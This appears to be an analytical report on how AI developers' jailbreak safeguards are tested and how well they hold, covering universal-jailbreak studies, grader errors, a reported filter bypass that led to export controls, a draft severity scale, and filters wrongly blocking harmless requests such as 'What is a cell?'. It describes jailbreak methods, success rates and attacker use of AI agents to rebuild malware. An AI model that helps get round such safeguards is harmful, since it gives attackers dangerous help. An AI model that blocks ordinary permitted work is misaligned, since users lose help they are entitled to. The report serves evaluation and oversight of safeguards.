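The team also found no universal jailbreak for the two older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to Timm and colleagues, the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. The highest figure is a statistical estimate of the minimum an attacker would have to spend, because the team never found a universal jailbreak for the strongest models. The costs also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking models than for estimating what an attacker would actually spend.

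Protection varied by domain as well as by company. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number in each of the other four domains. Many of the expert's jailbreaks worked in three or more domains, while most of those from the random search worked in only one. For Grok and Gemini, however, the expert's combinations worked best in the same domains as the random ones.

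### What the zeros mean

If none of 1,000 random trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three. Among 100 million combinations, that would mean up to about 300,000 working jailbreaks. An attacker would still need many tries to find one by chance, but the test can't show that none exist.

The grading also made a universal jailbreak hard to record. A language model scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and the answer had to pass all three checks. When members of the team labelled 600 answers by hand, they found that this grader had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If a jailbreak really works on a share *q* of the requests, the grader should on average report

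0.764*q* + 0.023(1 − *q*).

For that to reach 75%, *q* has to be about 98%. In biology the grader missed 33% of the successes, so on average even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and fail. The real effect is probably smaller, because a strong jailbreak produces clear answers that are easier to grade, and ten biology jailbreaks did pass on Grok 4.3. Still, the fact that none passed on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have missed jailbreaks but argue that this doesn't change the ranking of the models, which is reasonable because the results are so far apart.

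All 360 requests were harmful, so a service that refused everything would also have had a perfect score. Fable 5 was close to refusing everything in biology, because FAR.AI tested it in mid-July, before Anthropic narrowed its biology filter. The zero for biology therefore applies to a filter Anthropic has since replaced.

The most important limit is that FAR.AI used only static attacks, which don't change in response to the model's answers. It left out adaptive methods, which query the model repeatedly, because they cost too much to run across so many requests, but it notes that they can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique of this kind that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

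### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also used the test to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested types reliably produces usable help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail this standard.

The standard is deliberately low. FAR.AI says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure, but that failing it shows the developer has not adopted defences that competitors already use and have described publicly. That claim is easier to defend than one about how much protection is enough, which would require estimating the risk. The standard therefore depends on what the leading companies do, and FAR.AI plans to raise it as attacks and defences improve.

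The standard doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, but FAR.AI recommends several, including independent filters on inputs and outputs, classifiers that read the model's activations, and monitoring of the model's reasoning before it answers. It warns against relying solely on text-only filters, because disguised wording can often get past them.

FAR.AI links the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent that July. This explanation is plausible, but four companies are too few to separate the effect of the filters from other differences between their models.

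### How much effort the UK institute needed

AISI lets its experts keep working until they get past the safeguards, and it reports how long that took. Its findings are less reassuring than the zeros FAR.AI reported. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found weaknesses in every system the institute had tested, and AISI said these included universal jailbreaks.

The time needed to find a jailbreak has risen sharply in some cases. AISI compared two models released six months apart, and its experts took 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. Davies (2025), a member of AISI's staff, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

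The gains depend heavily on the subject. Davies reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. That fits with Anthropic having first built the filters for biological weapons. A good result in biology is therefore weak evidence of how the same model handles other harmful requests.

Davies attributed the improvement to investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. Across the models in the talk, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. If that pattern holds, companies can't expect their models to become harder to misuse just because they become more capable.

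The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak as "a roughly 40-fold improvement", but that figure comes from comparing only two models. The AI Security Institute said the time was rising only for certain models and certain kinds of request. Seven hours is also less than a day's work for an expert, who can then share the jailbreak with people who could never have found it themselves.

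These figures are for models released up to October 2025, so they don't cover Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. AISI wrote the report to show broad trends rather than to compare developers, so a customer can't use it to choose the better-protected service. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) proposes a way to estimate risk from such measurements.

### The US centre's role

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It and AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. In July 2026, the two bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability. That result does not measure how well the model's safeguards would prevent misuse.

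The US body also appears to have attacked safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 28 jailbreaks, including some developed by expert red-teamers at the UK and US institutes. Timm and colleagues cite it as evidence that jailbreaks stop degrading a model's answers as models become more capable. Anthropic's earlier tests on Claude Opus 4 had found that jailbreaks made answers much worse, but developers may no longer be able to count on this to make a jailbroken model less useful to an attacker.

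### Cisco's high success rates

A July 2026 news story appeared to contradict the good results for Anthropic and OpenAI. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, The Next Web's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, said that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. It also said that attacks on 15 models had succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time.

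The range matches the success rates in *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's report from May, Conley and Chang (2026). That report covered many kinds of harm, including hate speech, profanity and murder, so the range is not a success rate for biological weapons. The 88% figure is for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode turned off, while the Claude models in the test ranged from about 11% to 16%.

Conley and Chang also set out to measure the underlying models rather than finished products with content filters. They took the pass and fail labels from an existing dataset without rechecking them. Most combinations of model and type of harm had only five attacks, too few to show how the model handles that type of harm.

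The report is more useful for comparing single prompts with multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single prompts and 24.68% of multi-turn attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro failed on 18.10% and 73.35%. Three Amazon models failed less often on multi-turn attacks than on single prompts. A low failure rate on single prompts therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will perform when an attacker can respond to a refusal.

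The five-turn result for biological weapons is harder to assess because The Next Web does not give the number of attempts or any measure of how much the answers would have helped an attacker. Information about biological weapons could range from a general explanation to a usable procedure. The finding does show that the safeguards on all three chatbots let through answers that Cisco considered unsafe.

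### Why the results disagree

Testers disagree partly because some attacked the model alone and others attacked the whole service, including its filters. When Sharma and colleagues added filters to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most of the prepared jailbreaks that had worked on the model alone failed. Accurate tests of the model and of the whole service can therefore give very different numbers.

Testers also count different things, with FAR.AI counting techniques that work across a domain while others count individual attempts. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attempt counted as successful if at least four of five judges ruled it harmful. The strongest type of attack, an automated search that adapts to the model's answers, succeeded in 5.02% of attempts against Fable 5. This is consistent with FAR.AI's count of zero, because an attack can work occasionally without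 working across a domain. FAR.AI also left out this and other adaptive methods.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose an attacker has 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmful questions, and each jailbreak works on five questions chosen at random. The success rate per attempt is 5%, and no jailbreak is universal. But an attacker who tried every jailbreak on every question would get answers to about 99 of the questions, since the chance that all 100 jailbreaks fail on a given question is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. That would take 10,000 attempts, of which 9,500 would fail, so a service that tracks suspicious accounts might stop the attacker before they finished.

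The grading method can change a test's result even when the answers stay the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight types of attack on three small open models. When they translated harmful requests into less common languages, 96.0% of the attacks succeeded according to a grader that looked only for phrases of refusal, but 2.7% succeeded according to a grader that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The team looked at 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 contained neither a refusal nor any help, because they just translated the request back into English.

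No single grader was always the strictest. A third grader, a classifier trained on human preferences, scored the translation attacks at 62.7%. It scored attacks based on fictional scenarios at zero, while the grader that checked for specific answers scored them at 37.3%. Nobody can tell which grader was right without reliable human labels.

Conversations are especially hard to grade because a model may refuse the final request after giving useful information along the way. For several attack methods, *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared the success rate reported using the method's own grader to the rate when three graders had to agree. The rate fell most for methods with lenient graders, so part of the apparent difference between the attacks came from the grading.

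The number of attempts matters too. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack led another by 32 percentage points on one model, but trailed it by 50 points after they changed how many answers each attack could collect and how one of them searched. They also asked Llama 2, a small model from 2023, the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each without any jailbreak. The stricter grader counted half of the requests as successes, compared with none when the team asked only once. A well-protected service should do much better than Llama 2, but a test that allows only one attempt can still miss answers that a persistent user would get.

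| Test | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Fixed techniques that work on at least 75% of a domain's requests | None for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |
| AISI | Expert time needed to find a jailbreak | Ten minutes to seven hours for biological misuse |
| *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* | Single attempts that four of five judges rule harmful | 5.02% for the strongest attack on Fable 5 |
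| Conley and Chang | Multi-turn attacks on models, across many kinds of harm | 7.89% to 88.30% |

FAR.AI's figures are the best for comparing companies, because it used the same requests, techniques and grader for every model. AISI's figures are better evidence of what skilled attackers can do when free to adapt. Cisco's range is the least informative about the filters that developers built for biology and cybersecurity.

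### Which safeguards made the difference

An outside tester often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. FAR.AI's results therefore apply to a company's defences as a whole, and a buyer or regulator can't use them to decide which safeguard to require.

GovAI's August survey reviews the practice, evidence and limitations for each of the five safeguards it covers. It groups the safeguards by whether they change the model, apply to the deployed service, or inform decisions about release.

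The kind of evidence available differs by safeguard. Researchers have tested refusal training and filters most directly, because they can send the same attacks with a filter on and off. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing hazardous material from the training data of open protein models was effective and selective, but that the protection might not survive further training by someone else. Jailbreak tests provide very little evidence about access control, which depends on whether the company can spot a false identity or a stolen account.

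Outsiders would need more access to fill these gaps. In September, GovAI published a paper arguing for embedded assessments, which it says allow deeper study of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. An assessor who could see the filters' scores would know which layer stopped an attack and how close the attack came to getting through.

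## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning of a reported bypass of its cybersecurity filters. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone until 1 July. The company, the government and outside security experts disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and at least one expert denied that it was a bypass.

### The launch claims

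Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It said in the launch announcement that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours of testing, and that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The 1,000 hours are an estimate, and most of them appear to have been spent attacking a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had the same filter as Fable 5 and a closely related probe. By 5 June, participants in a public bounty on Opus 4.8 had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed amounted to roughly 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. A smaller private bounty on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreak.

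Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the developer interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A paying developer could do both, so in these respects the bounty made attacks harder than in ordinary use.

AISI, the UK government's institute, tested the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and made faster progress. Within a few hours, its staff had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a complete long one. AISI called these results interim. It warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time for testing and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

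Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's claim that outside organisations had not found one applied to long tasks, in which the model works through many steps by itself. In Anthropic's biology bounties, a jailbreak is universal if it gets answers to a whole list of questions, and AISI's first jailbreak might have met a similar standard. The stricter long-task definition is reasonable for cyberattacks, because much of the danger comes from a model carrying out an operation, but it also makes "no universal jailbreak" an easier claim to defend.

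Other testers, who mostly worked on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, had mixed results. Trajectory Labs found a way to make the model exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser, and needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version of the safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. Another organisation tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 itself, using single requests, and got no harmful answers.

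Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It also wanted any remaining universal jailbreak to be slow and costly enough that the company could detect the attempt before anyone used the jailbreak at scale. To help with detection, it began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days.

### What a serious bypass could release

Tests of Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, indicate what capabilities the filters were blocking. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 built a complete working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The test left out some of the browser's usual protections.

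AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks. The model completed an attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, but failed to complete one on an industrial control system. AISI judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The simulations had no human defenders, so attacks were probably easier than they would be against a well-run company.

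The filters reliably detected open attempts to use these abilities. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for the engine inside the Chrome browser, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but took an average of 27 turns to do so. A bypass is serious if it gives an attacker much of what Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, and a single forbidden answer may give almost none of that.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

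Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. It is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies the company with computing power, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all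 customers. Its other models remained available.

The government used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company without first consulting the public. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal basis was plausible but uncertain, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. He thought the justification for banning all foreign access depended partly on whether Anthropic's filters worked.

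### What is known of the government's reasons

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story based on a copy of the letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick could have named the users he feared without saying what the models would do for them or which weakness in the filters would allow it.

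David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused, and that the government imposed the controls as a last resort. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", which is far more serious than the minor, previously known vulnerabilities Anthropic described.

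In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. He said "it wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to CAISI, another part of the department. He also said other government departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

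In the answers S&P Global reported, Kessler did not say what the evaluation found. The government also had not disclosed the order itself when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* in June. Outsiders therefore had to infer the technical case for the controls from leaks, Sacks's description and opponents' accounts.

Some critics suspected political motives. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner cited the administration's hostility towards Anthropic and asked whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the controls. The government also reportedly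 had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. This history is a reason to publish the evidence, but it doesn't show that the officials' technical concern was wrong.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, and found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anyone who used the bypass to find these particular flaws therefore gained little or nothing.

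Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed the safeguards at all. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that they had used the model for ordinary defensive work, one of the most valuable things it can do. Anthropic had privately given her a paper on the bypass, apparently Amazon's, and she believed that no other outside expert had read it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models had similar abilities, but most signers had not seen the paper, so the letter is weak evidence about the bypass.

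Part of this disagreement is about what counts as bypassing the safeguards. The researchers did bypass them in the sense that Fable 5 initially refused their request and they then got results that its filters were set to block. But Anthropic classed the reported behaviour as a borderline case within the filters' safety margin, and Moussouris judged the same event by whether the result was dangerous.

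It is harder to tell what else the technique could have done. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted some. Such a test can show that someone got past a filter, but if weaker models can find the same flaws, it can't show how much of the stronger model's ability the technique unlocks. To find that out, testers would have to try the technique on problems that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models usually can't. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but didn't mention a test of this kind in its account of 30 June.

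Anthropic therefore had good evidence that the demonstrated results were harmless, but weaker published evidence that the technique was harmless. The government may have been worried about the technique. But Sacks's talk of a cyber weapon would need much stronger support than the results Anthropic and Moussouris described.

AISI's jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, so judging by the published descriptions, it was more worrying than Amazon's. Anthropic had disclosed it three days before the government acted. If the government had been responding only to the severity of known jailbreaks, AISI's would have been at least as good a reason for the controls.

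### The new filter and the return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials repeatedly over the next two weeks. The government allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter to detect the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company said the filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts it tested. The figure also covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter would handle a substantially different one.

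The fix may have made little difference to what an attacker could obtain in the reported cases, because Anthropic had found that the fallback model, Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The new filter would be more useful if the technique also worked on harder problems, since it would then keep attackers from using abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, the prediction about the fix was too pessimistic. But Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and after the model's return Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

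Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of the verdict, without test results. If the researchers thought this even of the original filters, then weak filters are a poor explanation for the controls. Officials may have considered strong filters insufficient for a model with these abilities, or the researchers may have reached their verdict only after the controls were in place.

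Lutnick cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models as the reason for withdrawing the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The new filter may not have been the main reason the controls were withdrawn, because Anthropic had also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The government's decision is therefore poor evidence of how much the new filter reduced the risk.

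### The draft severity scale

Anthropic concluded from the episode that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical).

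Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What reviewers judge | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or offensive tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
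| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak might be very hard to operate but valuable to an expert hacker, or easy to operate but useful only to a beginner.

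Reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit. Adding the scores makes sense on that reading. If *u*, *b*, *e* and *d* stand for the underlying amounts of uplift, breadth, ease and discoverability, and each score is a logarithm, then

log *u* + log *b* + log *e* + log *d* = log(*u* × *b* × *e* × *d*).

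The sum of the scores therefore represents a product of the four amounts. If a jailbreak gave no capability gain, that product would be zero, however easy or well known the jailbreak was, but a plain sum would still give it points on the other axes. To avoid this, Anthropic stops scoring when capability gain scores zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Reviewers may then raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks.

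In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, if a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, capability gain would have been above zero, so reviewers would have scored the remaining axes and added up the results. If they assessed the same behaviour today, capability gain would be zero and they would rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

### Where judgement remains

Applying the scale to the Amazon report would have made it clearer what the two sides disagreed about. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models implies a capability gain of zero, and therefore CJS-0, while Sacks's description implies a high gain. The other three axes matter only if Anthropic's comparison was wrong or incomplete, so a test on harder vulnerabilities would have been the most useful evidence.

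Reviewers may not have that evidence, because people who report a jailbreak may have tried only a few easy targets. Reviewers then have to decide whether to score what those people demonstrated or what the technique could probably do. If they score only what was demonstrated, a dangerous technique could get a zero on the scale's first axis. The draft does not make clear whether reviewers could still raise the level after the scoring had stopped.

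Choosing the comparison tools also takes judgement. A specialist using free software might take a week to find a flaw that the jailbroken model finds in a minute. Whether the free software counts as reaching "the same capability" depends on how much weight reviewers give to speed and skill. The size of each step on the severity scale is also uncertain. If "several times" means three, CJS-4 is 27 times as serious as CJS-1, and if it means five, CJS-4 is 125 times as serious. Anthropic gives no measurements to show which multiple is right.

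A score can quickly become outdated. A secret technique scores zero on discoverability but would get the full score as soon as someone published it. The four axes also don't measure whether criminals are already using a jailbreak. When Anthropic outlined the scale in June, its example of the most severe class was a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks. Reviewers would have to account for such use by raising the level.

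The more basic problem is that a developer drafted the scale for grading findings about its own products. A low score helps Anthropic argue that a model should stay online, and the company's defence in June depended on the one axis that can end the scoring by itself. Measuring uplift is still sensible, and the ban on lowering scores stops a company from arguing down a bad result at the end. But the ban can't prevent low scores on the individual axes, where the choice of comparison tools matters most.

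The partners' involvement only partly solves this. Amazon reported the bypass, which shows some willingness to find fault, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anthropic has also asked academics, civil society and governments for criticism. In late November 2026, its post still described the scale as an early draft.

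## What deployed systems show: wrongly blocked work and detected misuse

Developers have to study real traffic to learn how often a filter interrupts ordinary users and what criminals try to do with a model. Prepared tests and paid attackers only show how the filter handles requests chosen to test it.

Developers can find wrongly blocked requests in real traffic much more easily than misuse their filters missed. When a filter blocks a biologist's harmless question, the biologist notices and may complain. An attacker who gets dangerous help has good reason to keep quiet about it, and the developer has no block to count.

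### How often the filters interrupt people

Anthropic has published figures for several generations of its filters, but they use different measures.

| Filters | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons filters, January 2025 | 0.38 points more | Refused conversations, compared with the same model without the filters |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions in which any safeguard triggered |
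| Fable 5, August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks, compared with the launch filter |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | About 60% fewer | Cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, compared with Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 55% fewer | All blocks in early testing, compared with Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it said its revised filter had cut biology-related fallbacks by 85% across its products. In September, it said the filter fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two statements agree only if nearly all the original fallbacks came from such requests. If 80% did and the rest stayed the same, total biology fallbacks would have fallen by 68%. The August claim is still plausible, because the launch filter blocked almost all biology and far more people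 probably ask about symptoms than about virology.

Anthropic also described the September figure for cybersecurity in two ways, once as 60% fewer false positives and once as 60% fewer interventions, which would include correct blocks. Even after this reduction, Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's cyber filters to trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

For Fable 5.2, Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. These figures also give a rough idea of which filter interrupted people more. If nearly all of Fable 5.1's blocks were in these two fields, and *c* is the share that concerned cybersecurity, then

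0.60*c* + 0.40(1 − *c*) = 0.55,

so *c* is 0.75. About three-quarters of the interruptions would have come from the cyber filters.

Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If that is right, the filters have become better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. The block counts can't confirm this improvement, because a filter that misses more misuse also blocks less.

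The software developer Osmani listed requests that Fable 5 had needlessly sent to a weaker model, including one for a statistics calculator for clinical trial data, one for help with nicotine withdrawal and the question "What is a cell?" An error rate cannot be calculated from a list of complaints, but these examples show that some of the blocked requests carried no plausible risk.

### Requests, sessions and specialists

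The first two rows of the table measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's filters became up to 13 times as disruptive between January 2025 and June 2026. The first figure is an increase over the refusals the model would have made anyway, and it covers only filters for chemical weapons. The second is a total for several subjects, and it includes correct blocks and sessions in which a weaker model still gave an answer.

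The unit matters too. If a filter blocks each request with probability *q*, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one block in a session of *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A filter that blocks one request in 1,000 would interrupt about 4.9% of sessions with 50 requests. A filter that blocks one request in 200 would interrupt about the same share of sessions with ten requests. The share of interrupted sessions a developer reports can therefore rise just because its customers have started giving the model longer tasks.

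In practice, blocks cluster within sessions because the same material may come up repeatedly. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the cyber checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and the output of connected tools. A programmer could set off such a filter repeatedly with one file. Suppose every session has 50 requests and 5% of sessions contain blocks. The filter blocks 0.1% of all requests if each of those sessions has one block, but 1% if each has ten.

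An average also doesn't show which users are interrupted most. Suppose biologists account for 1% of sessions and the filter interrupts 80% of theirs, but only 4% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 4.76%, so the developer could truthfully report that its safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, even though the model is almost useless for biology. Cutting the biologists' rate in half would lower the average by only 0.4 percentage points.

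### The cost in benchmark scores

When a filter blocks a request, the fallback model may do the job just as well, so a count of blocks doesn't measure how much the user lost. Testers can estimate the loss by running the same model on the same benchmark tasks with stricter and looser filters.

Anthropic's September models Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter filters. In Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%. The gap of 5.1 percentage points should reflect the stricter filters and chance.

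When the filters intervened on this test, a fallback model finished the task. Fable therefore lost points only on tasks that Mythos could do and the fallback could not. If the filters intervened on a share *s* of the tasks, and Mythos and the fallback solved shares *m* and *f* of those, then

gap = *s*(*m* − *f*).

Since *m* − *f* is at most 1, the filters would have had to intervene on at least 5.1% of the tasks to cause the whole gap. If Mythos solved 80% of the affected tasks and the fallback solved 50%, the filters would have had to intervene on 17%.

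The gap may be partly or mostly due to chance. For a related test, Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model. If Terminal-Bench 4.0 is equally noisy, two runs could easily differ by five points even if the filters had no effect.

The scoring of blocked tasks can also distort a comparison. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5 scored 17.1%. When filters intervened, Fable 5 got a zero for the task, while a fallback model finished the task for Fable 5.1. This difference may explain some of the apparent improvement.

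Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, retested Fable 5 after it returned in July with a new cyber filter. The model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, roughly ten points below its June score. Opus 4.8, the older model to which the filter sends blocked requests, scored 45.3%, so the new filter appears to have removed about half of Fable 5's lead. Scores on professional services tasks hardly changed, as one would expect if the cyber filter caused the drop.

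Ten points is a large loss for a filter meant to stop one particular way of getting vulnerabilities out of the model. The total loss from filtering is larger, because Fable 5 already had cyber filters in June. But Mercor measured the ten-point loss before the improvements of September and November, so it is probably smaller now.

The loss is much greater on cybersecurity tasks, because Anthropic intends the filters to hand that work to Opus 4.8. Franzen's article on the November models, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), notes that Mythos had the leading reported results in cybersecurity and protein design, two areas in which Fable's filters withhold help from the public. Some defenders can recover part of what they lose. Pogorelec reports that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the access programme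 for security professionals.

### Cyber operations that Anthropic found

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on misuse they have disrupted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, so the cases don't indicate how common misuse is.

In the cyber cases, the attackers used Claude for much more than advice:

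- Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Their AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware and rebuilt it if so.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them university students, targeted roughly 50 organisations and ran an automated search for unknown vulnerabilities in security products.
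- A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it.
- A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics.

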